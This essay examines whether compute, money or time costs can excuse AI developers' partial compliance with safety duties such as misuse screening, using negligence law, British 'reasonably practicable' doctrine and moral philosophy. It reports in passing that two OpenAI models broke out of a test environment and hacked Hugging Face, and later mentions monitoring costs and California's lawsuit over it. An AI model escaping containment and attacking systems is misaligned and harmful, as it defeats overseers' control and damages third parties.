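# Can compute or cost burdens excuse partial non-compliance with a safety duty?

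## What it means to plead cost against a safety duty

A safety duty is a requirement to take steps that reduce the risk of harm to others. The companies that build the largest AI models have many such duties, including testing models for dangerous abilities, blocking requests for help with weapons, protecting model files from theft and reporting serious accidents. The burden of a duty is the computing power ("compute"), money, staff and time needed to meet it. A developer that does only part of what a duty requires is in partial non-compliance, and it may argue that the burden of doing the rest would have been too great.

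A safety duty can impose a heavy burden. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another firm, Hugging Face. OpenAI then tightened security across its research. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and puts the compute for monitoring at roughly 20% of the compute the monitored models use. The question also arises at Anthropic, which in February 2026 turned some of its unilateral promises into recommendations for the whole industry, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

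The claim "it cost too much" is ambiguous. What it can establish depends on the kind of duty, how the developer fell short, and what the developer means by cost.

### Moral, legal and self-imposed duties

A moral duty holds whether or not anyone has passed a law or made a promise. Suppose a developer discovers that its model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. The developer owes some protection to the people the virus might kill, even though they are not its customers and no statute mentions them. Philosophers disagree about how much protection it owes and whether its own losses reduce that amount.

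A legal duty comes from a statute or from the courts. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that New York and Illinois have since adopted similar legal frameworks.

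Even without a statute about AI, courts can also hold a developer to a duty of care, which is a required standard of conduct for avoiding harm to others. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry weight in American negligence law, because judges ask what practice would have been reasonable. It cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach because it compared the price of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo.

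A self-imposed duty comes from a public commitment rather than a law. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. Today, developers more often commit through a frontier safety framework, a published policy in which a developer states which capabilities require which safeguards.

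One act can fall under all three kinds of duty, and SB 53 was written to make two of them overlap. A developer decides what to put in its framework, and the statute penalises it for departing from that framework. A plea of cost may therefore succeed against one duty and fail against another. For example, a company might have a good moral reason to break a promise about compute and still owe the state a penalty.

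### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a developer must screen every request to its model for signs that the user wants help with biological weapons. The developer spends $200 million a year on inference, the compute a finished model uses to answer users, and screening every request would add $20 million a year. Full screening would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%, but the developer screens only 70% of requests.

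Real companies run systems like this. Anthropic (2026) describes using classifiers, programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden, to check its models' inputs and outputs and block help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI instead looks for misbehaviour by the model itself, and monitors all outside use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involves tools, "with significant compute cost".

The drop from 1% to 0.5% in the example is the effect of screening every request, and nobody has measured the effect of screening 70%. If the developer picks the unscreened requests at random, an attacker can keep trying until one gets through, but the gap may hardly matter if those requests all come from laboratories the developer has already vetted. The figures also don't show why the developer stopped at 70%, and most of the argument about its plea will depend on the reason.

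### Shortfalls in scope, standard and timing

The invented developer does everything the duty requires, but only for some requests. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI's internal monitoring was also limited in scope. The company concentrated on internal use of its most advanced models and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. That gap did not necessarily breach any duty, but it shows how a developer short of compute is likely to ration a safeguard.

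A developer falls short in standard when it covers everything, but less well than the duty requires. It might run all requests through a cheap keyword filter when the duty calls for a trained classifier, so everyone gets only partial protection.

A shortfall in timing means the developer meets the duty late. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, so a complete and accurate report on day 40 is partial non-compliance. Releasing a product in June and switching on the required screening in September is also partial non-compliance. The developer eventually complies in full, but harm can happen before then, and for a fast-moving product the delay may cover most of its useful life.

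Actual disputes tend to mix these. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework, written to meet SB 53, under which it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI then released three models without publishing any tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI did publish assessments under an older framework, but according to the Midas Project that framework does not assess loss of control, one of the four dangers. If the allegation is right, OpenAI fell short in scope on loss of control and in standard on the other three dangers. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies, and has not pleaded cost.

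### Being unable and preferring not to

A developer that says it lacked the compute for a safeguard may mean that it could not get the compute at any price, or that it had the compute, or could have bought it, but preferred to use the compute or money for something else. The two are easy to confuse because the safety team sees the same result either way, a refused request for chips.

OpenAI's 2023 pledge appears to be a case of preference. The company had set up its Superalignment team to do the research. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, even though the team's total allocation never came close to 20%. By their account, the chips existed but went to other work. OpenAI has since maintained that the pledge covered safety work across the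 whole company and that it is still honoring that pledge. One of Kahn's sources added that the team never learned how the company meant to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. That makes it hard to say how far behind the company was at any given time, but easier to say that a team denied even modest requests was not on track.

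A developer that preferred to use its compute for something else has to defend that choice, and can't just cite a shortage of compute as its excuse. The choice isn't necessarily wrong, since any company that buys one thing goes without another, and the other use might be a medical service or a different safety project.

Sometimes a company really cannot carry out a safety measure. Anthropic said in 2026 that it had put its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in place "at reasonable costs", but that the protections it had once planned for more capable models "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", so no single company can buy that level of protection at any price.

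Many cases lie in between. A start-up may find plenty of chips for sale but lack the money to buy them. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a 2025 letter in which OpenAI made this point to California's governor: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." The obstacle is real for the start-up, even though a richer company could overcome it.

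A developer that lacks the compute to screen every request it receives may still be able to comply by answering fewer requests and screening all of those.

### Four things the plea can amount to

Philosophers and lawyers distinguish two ways of answering an accusation. A justification is a reason that makes departing from a duty right, or at least permissible. An excuse is a reason to blame someone less, or not at all, for an act that was still wrong. Kelly's *What Is an Excuse?* gives the example of a thief who is desperate for money to treat a sick child. Most people would blame this thief less than one who steals for fun, and they can do so without thinking the theft was right. Excuses of this sort come in degrees, so a person can be partly excused.

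A developer that pleads cost may be offering a justification or an excuse, or it may be denying that it needs either.

A developer denies that it breached a duty when it claims that the duty never reached this far. The hypothetical developer might say that it only ever had to take precautions at a reasonable cost, and that screening the last 30% of requests would have cost more than that. Acceptable cost would then be an existence condition, meaning that there is no duty without it. A lawyer would more likely say that the duty of care existed, but that the standard of care, the amount of precaution it required, stopped short of full screening. On either account, the developer has not breached a duty. OpenAI gave this type of answer, though not about cost, in February 2026, after the Midas Project accused it of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework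 required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the watchdog had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous".

Alternatively, the developer may accept that it had a duty to screen everything but claim that the duty was outweighed. Perhaps the only compute available was running an emergency service for hospitals, and full screening would have shut that service down. This is a justification, and it rests on an all-things-considered judgement, which weighs the duty against every competing reason to decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* draws the same distinction in discussing how much morality can demand of people. Some theories weaken the duty itself, while others leave it at full strength and weigh the burden on the agent against it. The difference matters in practice because a developer whose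 duty was outweighed may still owe disclosure, some interim protection, or compensation.

Or the developer may offer an excuse, admitting that it did wrong but claiming that it deserves less blame. For example, its chip supplier may have failed to deliver a week before release, and its managers, under great pressure, may have kept the service running when they should have cut it back.

Finally, the plea may fail. If the developer had the compute to comply but used it to launch a product earlier, it is only saying that it preferred the earlier launch to full compliance. Unless it can give a further reason why the launch mattered enough, the plea does not make the breach any less serious.

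| What the plea establishes | Blame | Compensation if harm follows | Next decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty reached this far | None | None for breach of this duty | May continue until a change in cost or risk extends the duty |
| The duty was outweighed | None for the choice itself | May still be due, as part of the remainder | Must weigh the matter again when costs or risks change |
| The breach was wrong but less blameworthy | Reduced, sometimes to nothing | Due as for any other breach | Must comply; an excuse is not permission to repeat the act |
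| Nothing: the plea fails | Full | Due | Must comply, or stop the activity that gives rise to the duty |

The compensation column can require a blameless party to pay. This may seem harsh, but Kelly points out that tort law, under which victims sue for damages, does it routinely. A person who damages someone's property while heroically saving a life may have to pay for the damage, and the victim of a wrongful injury does not have to prove that the defendant meant harm. The court considers the victim's loss and how a reasonable person would have behaved. An AI developer with a sympathetic explanation involving its chip supplier may therefore escape much of the blame and still owe full compensation.

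For the public, the last column probably matters most, because a developer faces the same choice again with every new model. A developer that had a justification may do the same thing again if the facts are the same, but one that had only an excuse has conceded that it should have cut back the service when the chips failed to arrive, so it has to do so the next time that happens.

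## First view: high cost limits the duty itself

On the first view, a developer that leaves out a safety measure because it costs too much has not breached its duty. The duty never included that measure, so the developer has no failure to justify or excuse.

The view is attractive because almost nobody thinks safety duties are unlimited. A car maker could save lives by building cars that cannot go faster than 20 miles an hour, and a hospital could prevent some infections by giving every patient a private room. Few people would say that either breaches a duty by not doing so. The simplest explanation is that the cost of a precaution helps determine whether it is required. If so, the hypothetical developer that screens 70% of requests may be fully complying with a smaller duty.

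### The assistance principle

Philosophers have developed this idea most fully for duties to help. Under the assistance principle, a person who can protect someone's important interests at not too high a cost has a moral duty to do so. In Peter Singer's well-known example, a passer-by who sees a toddler drowning in a pond must wade in, even if doing so ruins a pair of shoes. The duty exists only if the cost is not too high, so a passer-by who would probably drown too has no duty to attempt the rescue.

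Stephanie Collins argues in *When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?* that the costs and benefits to both the helper and the person helped count, each weighted by its likelihood. A reward from the toddler's parents that covers the shoes would cancel that cost, while a concussion caused by a clumsy rescuer would count against the rescue. A duty arises only if the expected benefits to the two of them at least equal the expected costs. Collins makes an exception for a few very grave losses, perhaps including the loss of basic civil rights or a close relative, which can prevent a duty from arising whatever the benefits.

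She also measures the cost to the helper against what would have happened to the helper otherwise, and says the value of the loss does not depend on how the helper feels about it. Both points limit what a developer can cite as an excuse. The cost of using chips for screening is the value of whatever else the developer would have done with them. A delay to a June launch is no more costly because managers care intensely about it.

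Small burdens can add up to a large one. Collins imagines Peter, who alone could rescue 100 children but would fall dangerously ill if he rescued more than ten. In her view, he has no duty to rescue all 100, but he must still rescue ten, and he should rank the rescues by importance and work down the list. Similarly, a developer that really had reached the limit of what morality can demand would owe only partial screening, but it would have to start with the requests most likely to be dangerous. A developer that screened a random 70% of requests, when it could have screened the riskiest 70%, would breach even this reduced duty.

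Suppose someone else could help at lower cost, such as a cloud company that hosts the model and could screen requests for half the price. According to Collins, the developer would still have a duty, but it would be weaker and more easily outweighed by a competing duty. This holds only if the better-placed helper would actually help. In her example, Ash has broken his leg, and his housemate Brandy is best placed to take him to hospital but would rather watch television. Their neighbour Cara, who knows this, has a strong duty to take him. Similarly, the developer's duty is not weakened if it knows the cloud company will never screen anything.

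### Helping people and endangering them

Singer's passer-by did not push the toddler into the pond. Someone who did could hardly refuse to wade in because it would ruin a pair of shoes, and most people would expect that person to accept a broken arm. Collins assumes only that high cost can limit duties to assist, and leaves open whether it limits any others. In their discussion of human rights in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) separate negative duties not to harm people from positive duties to assist those who lack what they need.

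Some of a developer's safety work is assistance, such as using its model to find and report flaws in other firms' software. The developer may have had no part in creating that danger. Screening, by contrast, is meant to stop the developer's own product from helping someone commit mass murder. The assistance principle therefore supports the developer much less than it first seems to.

This objection need not defeat the first view, because even a negative duty has to allow for the burden of compliance when the harm is only a risk. A duty never to expose anyone to any risk would forbid driving and most of ordinary life. Simons points out in *Negligence* (1999) that the ordinary idea of negligence already allows for this burden. We can call a killing intentional and still ask whether it was justified, for example by self-defence, but calling someone negligent already implies that they should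 have taken the precaution, all things considered. Someone who left out a precaution that was too expensive to be worth taking was therefore not negligent in the first place.

Simons adds that a more likely or more serious risk generally needs a stronger justification. He also thinks that the size of the benefit doesn't settle whether imposing a risk is justified. He describes two speeding drivers. Amy is taking her child to hospital in an apparent emergency. Beatrice is going to a business meeting, and if she misses it, a new health system might be delayed and several people might die as a result. Amy seems justified and Beatrice does not, although Beatrice's journey may save more people. A developer that skimps on screening to free compute for medical research has an argument much like Beatrice's, because the benefit is real but indirect, and strangers bear the risk.

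### Cost and the existence of a legal duty

In a negligence case, cost can matter at two stages. The judge first decides whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. If it did, the judge or jury, usually the jury in an American court, decides whether the defendant's precautions met the standard of care.

Developers will find it hard to win at the duty stage. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that American tort law already requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property that their activities foreseeably put at risk. In one of their examples, a company releases a model without carefully checking how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses the model to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think the company is plausibly liable under existing law. A developer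 that denies owing a duty in such a case has to argue for an exception.

In California, that argument would begin with *Rowland v. Christian*, a 1968 decision of the state's supreme court. Nancy Christian knew that the handle of her bathroom tap was cracked but did not warn her guest, James Rowland, who badly injured his hand on it. The court let his claim proceed and listed the considerations that could justify an exception to the general duty of care. One is the burden on the defendant and the consequences for the community of imposing a duty. Others include the foreseeability of the harm, the moral blame attached to the defendant's conduct and the availability of insurance.

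In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), the same court explained that judges should use the *Rowland* factors, including burden, to decide whether to exempt a whole category of conduct, and should leave the details of one defendant's behaviour to the jury. A developer could argue that no AI company should have to answer for crimes that strangers commit with its models, because the burden of preventing them all would be ruinous. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers in this way, partly because the judges thought liability would be bad for society. But *Rowland* is little help to a developer that only wants to be excused from the last 30% of its screening.

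The defendant's own means matter more when the defendant did not create the danger. The leading case is the Privy Council's *Goldman v Hargrave* (1966), an appeal from Australia. In February 1961, lightning set fire to a redgum tree on Allan Goldman's land. He cleared the ground around it, sprayed the area with water and had the tree cut down the next day. He then left the fire to burn itself out, although he could have extinguished it with water. A few days later the wind strengthened, the temperature rose to 105°F, and the fire spread to his neighbours' properties.

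Goldman lost because he could easily have put out the fire. But the judges said the law must take account of the modest resources of a landowner who has had a hazard "thrust upon him through no seeking or fault of his own". Requiring him to spend excessively would be unjust, so he owes only what can reasonably be expected in his individual circumstances. Lawyers now call this a "measured duty".

A poor landowner may therefore owe less than a rich one when lightning starts a fire on their land. An AI developer can seldom ask for the same treatment, since it chose to build the model and hopes to profit from it. Goldman's position is much closer to that of a volunteer-run website that hosts other people's models and discovers that someone has uploaded one designed to write malware.

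### The Hand formula

Most pleas of cost belong to the later stage, where the question is how much care was reasonable. Learned Hand, who also decided the 1932 tugboat case, gave American courts a formula for this question. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank after the man in charge of it had been away for 21 hours. To decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard, Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). The owner was negligent if

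B < P × L

When a precaution lowers the risk without removing it, P is the amount by which the probability of harm falls. In the invented example, P is half a percentage point and L is $10 billion, so P × L is $50 million a year. Full screening costs $20 million, which is less than the harm it is expected to prevent, so a developer that omits it is negligent. Collins's test gives the same answer, because the expected benefit to the possible victims exceeds the developer's cost by $30 million. If full screening cost $100 million, the developer could omit it without being negligent.

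That calculation compares full screening with no screening, but the developer already screens 70% of requests, so it has to justify leaving out the other 30%. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of requests, screening the rest would take another $6 million a year. The benefit is unknown, but $6 million is 0.06% of $10 billion, so the developer avoids negligence only if screening the remaining requests would lower the yearly chance of disaster by no more than 0.06 percentage points, or 12% of the reduction that full screening achieves. That is believable if the remaining requests all come from vetted laboratories, but hard to believe if the developer leaves requests out at random.

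The result also depends on the dollar value placed on the harm. Simons discusses a famous story about the Ford Pinto, but calls it mythical. In the story, a car maker finds that it could strengthen the fuel tanks of 12.5 million vehicles for $11 each, which would prevent 180 deaths from burns, 180 serious burn injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. At $200,000 per death, $67,000 per injury and $700 per vehicle, the benefit is $49.5 million and the cost is $137.5 million, so the company leaves the cars as they are. Ford did not rely on these figures in deciding against stronger tanks, and the low value for a life came from a federal agency. At $1 million per death, the benefit would have been about $194 million, which is more than the cost, and the company would have been negligent.

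B is also open to argument. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main basis for developers' liability, partly because it gives more weight than rival rules to the benefits a risky activity brings to outsiders. On this approach, a developer whose filter would wrongly block vaccine researchers could count the researchers' losses as a reason not to use it. This may be a better argument than the developer's own computing costs.

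### Gross disproportion

British safety regulators lean further towards precaution. Many British safety duties require an employer to do whatever is "reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal interpreted those words in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about the roof and sides of an underground road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner should weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of the precaution. The owner could leave the precaution out only if there was a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant by comparison.

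Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law, has built its guidance for inspectors on this passage. The guidance says a company may have to take a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents. HSE has no fixed rule for how much more, but some of its inspectors use rules of thumb that go back to a 1987 inquiry into a nuclear power station. Under these, a company can be expected to take a precaution that costs up to three times its benefits where workers are at risk. For members of the public, the limit is twice the benefits if the risk is low and ten times if it is high.

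HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is one in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Preventing the explosion has an expected benefit of only £9,283. The company might still have to spend ten times that amount, or about £93,000.

If a cost is grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds three times the benefit, a multiple used here for illustration, the limit in the screening example rises from $50 million to $150 million. The developer would have to screen every request whether that cost $20 million or $100 million, although the Hand formula would excuse it at $100 million. The car maker in the Pinto story would also have had to strengthen the fuel tanks, because the cost was only about 2.8 times the benefit.

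HSE also restricts what a company can count as a burden. Whether the company can afford the measure is irrelevant. The Court of Appeal took the same view in *R v Howe*, a leading case on sentencing for safety offences, reasoning that people who work for small firms would otherwise be in more danger than those who work for large ones. The company must subtract any savings from the measure, and may not use the price of a deluxe version when a basic one would be enough. If production is only postponed, the company can count little more than the interest on the delayed income and some extra running costs. By analogy, a developer that delays a launch by a month could not claim a whole month's revenue if it will earn most of that money later. It would have a stronger claim for a model that newer ones will soon make obsolete, since some of those sales would be lost permanently. HSE does not let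 companies count costs that fall on other people, so the developer could not count the burden on the blocked vaccine researchers.

Under the guidance, a measure that is too expensive across a whole system may still be reasonably practicable where the risk is especially high or the cost especially low. For example, a developer that could not reasonably screen everything might still have to screen all new customers. Where several options are reasonably practicable, the developer must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper. It must therefore screen all requests, rather than 70% of them, unless the extra cost is grossly disproportionate to the extra benefit.

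The legal basis for this is weaker than HSE's confident tone suggests. The lawyers Elliott and Appleby point out that the judges in *Edwards* did not apply the test, because they had too little evidence about the risk and the cost. A few years later, in *Marshall v Gotham*, the House of Lords considered the case of a miner killed when an undetectable geological fault caused a roof to fall. None of the judges used the phrase "gross disproportion". Lord Reid said that an employer must take a practicable precaution unless that would be unreasonable in the whole circumstances. He decided that propping up every roof would have been unreasonable because the danger was very rare, the expense was considerable, and the props would have given incomplete protection and a false sense of security.

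The most direct challenge came in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), which the UK Supreme Court decided by three votes to two. The case concerned knitting workers with damaged hearing. The Court of Appeal had said there must be "at least a substantial disproportion" before cost could outweigh a precaution. Lord Mance, who gave the leading judgment in the Supreme Court, called this "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that required only what was reasonably practicable. He thought the statutory test largely matched the ordinary duty of care, which weighs the risk against the steps needed to address it. If he was right, the British test is close to the Hand formula, and a developer facing a cost of $100 million could leave out full screening after all. But the remark did not decide the case, because Lord Mance had already found for most of the employers on the ground that judges should assess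 a workplace's safety by the standards of its time. HSE has kept gross disproportion in its guidance.

Elliott and Appleby suggest going further in criminal cases and moving the threshold threefold in the employer's favour, because a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In the screening example, refusing to spend would be a crime only if full screening cost less than about $17 million. A developer that refused to spend $20 million would have to pay damages to any victims but would not be guilty of a crime.

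If everyone knew the true costs and risks, it would be hard to defend making a company spend $150 million to prevent $50 million of harm, since the same money could probably save more lives elsewhere. HSE's better argument is that risk estimates are imprecise, and a bias towards safety offers some protection when an estimate is too low. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk are far less precise than estimates for a chemical plant, so this argument is stronger for AI than for the industries HSE had in mind. Some standards rule out balancing cost against benefit at all, and they belong to the fourth view.

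### When safeguards get cheaper

A duty that depends on cost requires more when the cost falls. Suppose full screening has a benefit of $50 million and costs $100 million in the first year, so the developer may omit it under the Hand formula. By the second year, better engineering has reduced the cost to $40 million. The developer must now screen every request, although the law is the same and the model is no more dangerous. HSE tells its inspectors that new technology can make a higher standard reasonably practicable, and that a practice everyone in an industry follows may no longer be good enough.

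More capable models can have the same effect by raising the risk. If a new model doubled the harm that screening would prevent, a developer that could reasonably have refused to spend $60 million on the old model would have to spend it on the new one.

Timing can matter too. HSE accepts that adding a safeguard to an existing plant may cost more than designing it into a new one, and that an old plant has fewer years left to repay the expense. A developer might therefore have a good reason to leave a weaker filter on a model that it will retire in three months, but that reason would not apply to its next model.

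This may discourage developers from looking for cheaper safeguards, since they could hope to limit their duty by not finding any. Courts can respond by asking what a reasonable company would have found out. HSE similarly expects companies to keep good practice under review.

*Baker* shows how a company's own knowledge can extend its duty. For years, official guidance in Britain had treated 90 decibels as the limit for continuous noise at work. The Supreme Court held that most of the employers could rely on that limit until the end of the 1980s. Two larger groups, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, had understood by early 1983 that quieter noise could damage some workers' hearing, so the court held them liable from the start of 1985.

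The trial judge had allowed employers two years, from 1983 to 1985, to measure the noise, settle on a policy and introduce ear protection, and the Supreme Court accepted that period. A developer that switches on a safeguard some months after learning it needs one may therefore still be within the standard of care, provided it used the time to put the safeguard in place. But two years would be very generous for software, and is longer than many models stay on the market.

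### Unknown probabilities

An engineer can use past failures of valves, pipes and similar plants to estimate how often a chemical plant will explode. There is no comparable record of pandemics caused with the help of AI. Critics can therefore object that the probability (P) in the Hand formula is a guess, and that multiplying it by an enormous loss (L) gives a result that looks more precise than the evidence allows.

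A rough estimate is sometimes enough to apply the formula. If full screening costs $20 million and a disaster would cause $10 billion in losses, screening is worth its cost when it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. If every credible estimate of the reduction lies between 0.3 and 3 points, the developer must screen. But if the estimates run from 0.05 to 5 points, the expected benefit could be anywhere from $5 million to $500 million, and the developer can't tell from the formula whether it must screen.

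The outcome may then depend on who has to prove the case. In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, so uncertainty about the risk tends to favour the developer. Under the statute in *Baker*, once a worker had shown that the workplace was unsafe, the employer had to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable, so uncertainty counts against an employer that pleads cost.

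HSE takes a similar approach to doubtful figures. It warns that the estimates in a cost-benefit analysis may be wrong by a factor of three or more, so a cost only slightly above the limit is not a convincing reason to leave out a safeguard unless the company has used cautious figures. In the screening example, a developer whose estimate of the benefit could be three times too low might have to show that the cost exceeded $450 million rather than $150 million.

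A very low probability of success does not by itself cancel a duty. Collins gives the example of an asteroid that will kill everyone on Earth unless someone hits it with a rocket. A person who could fire the rocket may have a duty to do so even if it will probably miss, because so much is at stake.

For the very worst risks, though, the same reasoning can produce extremely large figures. HSE's checklist values preventing one death at about £1.3 million, in 2003 prices. At that price, with eight billion people alive, a safeguard that lowered the yearly chance of human extinction by one in a million would be worth more than £10 billion a year. If it lowered the chance by one in ten million, it would be worth about £1 billion a year. A developer could not determine from any available evidence which figure is closer to the truth, so the formula cannot show where the duty ends for these risks.

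Anyone who holds the first view therefore needs another way to set the limit in such cases. HSE mostly relies on established good practice. Its inspectors usually compare a company's measures with those recommended by the best guidance for its industry, and the company cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to argue for less effective ones. Legislators can also set the limit in advance, as some AI statutes do with thresholds for computing power and revenue.

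### Who makes the estimates

The developer usually knows the most about what a safeguard costs and how much good it does, but it also gains from overstating the cost and understating the risk. A company that wanted to avoid full screening could base its cost estimate on the most expensive filter on the market, or its risk estimate on the assumption that attackers give up after one attempt.

HSE expects this and tells inspectors to challenge costs that look excessive and to check that the company has counted every benefit. It also wants to see how the result changes under different assumptions. An inspector can make these checks before anyone is hurt, while a court in a negligence case usually makes them afterwards. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a final judgment can take years and that most viable claims settle before then.

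Courts also make mistakes in the other direction. Simons stresses that negligence depends on what the defendant should have known when it made the decision. But psychologists have found that people who know a risky decision ended in harm estimate the original risk to be much higher. A jury that has heard about a disaster may overestimate P and find a developer negligent for a decision that was reasonable at the time.

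Even a developer with honest estimates may have a financial reason to ignore them. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company cannot pay out more than it has, so the threat of damages deters it less when the possible harm exceeds its worth. If the invented developer were worth $2 billion, it could lose no more than that in a $10 billion disaster. Full screening would then save it an expected $10 million a year in damages, which is less than the $20 million cost, so the developer would save money by omitting the screening even though the omission would be negligent.

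Ramakrishnan also points out that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. This is especially worrying because society depends on them to discover those risks. In *Baker*, the employers who knew most about the danger were liable first, and a developer's lawyers could easily conclude, wrongly, that it is safer to know less. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation in advance, with government bodies or neutral experts checking whether developers are properly investigating and reducing the risks.

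An American court may soon have to examine a developer's precautions in detail. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the Hugging Face incident. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) reports the state's allegation that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. A developer that cited cost in its defence against such a claim would need to show what the missing safeguard would have cost and how much risk it would have removed. A court would give much more weight to estimates that staff wrote down before the incident than to calculations that lawyers commissioned afterwards.

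## Second view: the duty stands but can be outweighed

On the second view, the developer in the invented example has a duty to screen every request. That duty exists however much screening costs, but the cost can sometimes outweigh it. When it does, a developer that screens only 70% of requests acts permissibly but still leaves part of its duty unfulfilled.

Under the first view, the same developer would be fully compliant. The two views may lead to the same decision about screening, but they differ on what the developer owes other people afterwards.

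### Ross's prima facie duties

The best-known version of this view comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross. Suppose a man has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way he finds the victims of a serious accident. Ross (1930) thought in *The Right and the Good* that the man should break his promise and help them, but that the promise still counts. Ross called keeping it a prima facie duty, meaning an act that would be the man's actual duty if nothing weightier conflicted with it. He compared this to gravity, where a body tends to move towards each of the bodies around it, and its actual path depends on all of those pulls together.

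Ross listed several prima facie duties, including keeping promises, repairing wrongs, doing good to others and not injuring them. He thought the duty not to injure people was stricter than the duty to do them good, since we would not usually think it right to kill one person to keep another alive. The developer's moral duty to screen is mainly of the stricter kind, because screening stops its own product from helping a killer. If the developer has publicly promised to screen every request, it also has a duty to keep that promise. Providing an emergency service for hospitals, which might need the same compute, falls under the duty to do good.

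The hospital service would therefore have to do far more good than the screening. Ross imagined that keeping a promise would bring one person 1,000 units of good, while another act would bring someone else 1,001. He thought a difference that small could not justify breaking the promise. The Hand formula, by contrast, would not require spending $51 million on a precaution that prevents $50 million of harm.

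Ross gave no formula for how large the gap must be and didn't think there could be one. He compared the decision to judging a poem that is beautiful in some respects and not in others. Whoever decides takes a "moral risk" of being wrong. *More Right than Wrong*, a later paper on Ross, objects that he never makes sense of how prima facie duties relate to a person's actual duty. It proposes to speak only of what someone has most duty to do. That would suit partial non-compliance quite well, because a person can have more or less duty to do something, and the difference between 70% and full screening is also one of degree.

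The developer's own losses hardly appear on Ross's list. He wrote that much of our duty consists in respecting other people's rights and interests "whatever the cost to ourselves may be". A developer can use Ross's list to appeal to the hospitals, but it would have to add to the list to appeal to its own profits.

### Reasons that require and reasons that permit

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two ways philosophers have counted an agent's own costs to make morality less demanding. The first treats a cost as a requiring reason, one that tends to make avoiding the cost compulsory. If the developer's reason to save money is stronger than its reason to protect people, it must save the money. Oddly, a developer that paid for full screening anyway, out of caution, would then be acting wrongly, although most people would admire it.

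Douglas Portmore avoids that result by weighing the reasons in two stages. In an early version of his view, people may always do what their moral reasons favour, or what all their reasons together favour, including selfish ones. The cautious developer therefore does nothing wrong by paying for the screening. In later work, Portmore judges long sequences of acts before single ones. A good life has a reasonable balance of altruism and self-interest, but a person can volunteer today and relax tomorrow, or do the reverse.

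A developer might use this to defend weak screening this year by saying it could do better next year, but it could say the same every year. Portmore limits this defense by also requiring people to take the good of others seriously in what they actually do over time. Even so, better screening next year would not help someone who dies in an attack this year.

The other approach treats the cost as a permitting reason, which allows people to protect their own interests without obliging them to. Samuel Scheffler suggested that people may give their own good more weight than other people's, perhaps up to ten times more. Thomas Hurka and Esther Shubert describe a permission that has its own weight and can outweigh a duty. On either account, the developer may leave out an expensive safeguard or choose to pay for it. This approach is closer to how most people think about sacrifice.

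Letting a developer give its own costs extra weight could also excuse a great deal of non-compliance. If it could multiply those costs by ten, the $20 million for full screening would count as $200 million. That exceeds the $50 million of expected harm, so the developer could refuse. It could also refuse any other safeguard with the same benefit that cost more than $5 million. The British test of gross disproportion applies the multiplier to the expected harm instead, which favours the people at risk.

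Scheffler meant his multiplier for duties to do good, and philosophers disagree about whether an agent's own losses can outweigh a duty not to harm. Some hold that they never can. Others let them count but think they will rarely be enough. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a killing that would be permissible only if it saved 100 strangers. If the killer's own life counts as much as ten others, saving that life alone could never justify the killing, but the killing might be permissible if it saved 90 people including the killer. Similarly, the developer's losses might settle a close case in which the hospitals already had a strong claim to the compute.

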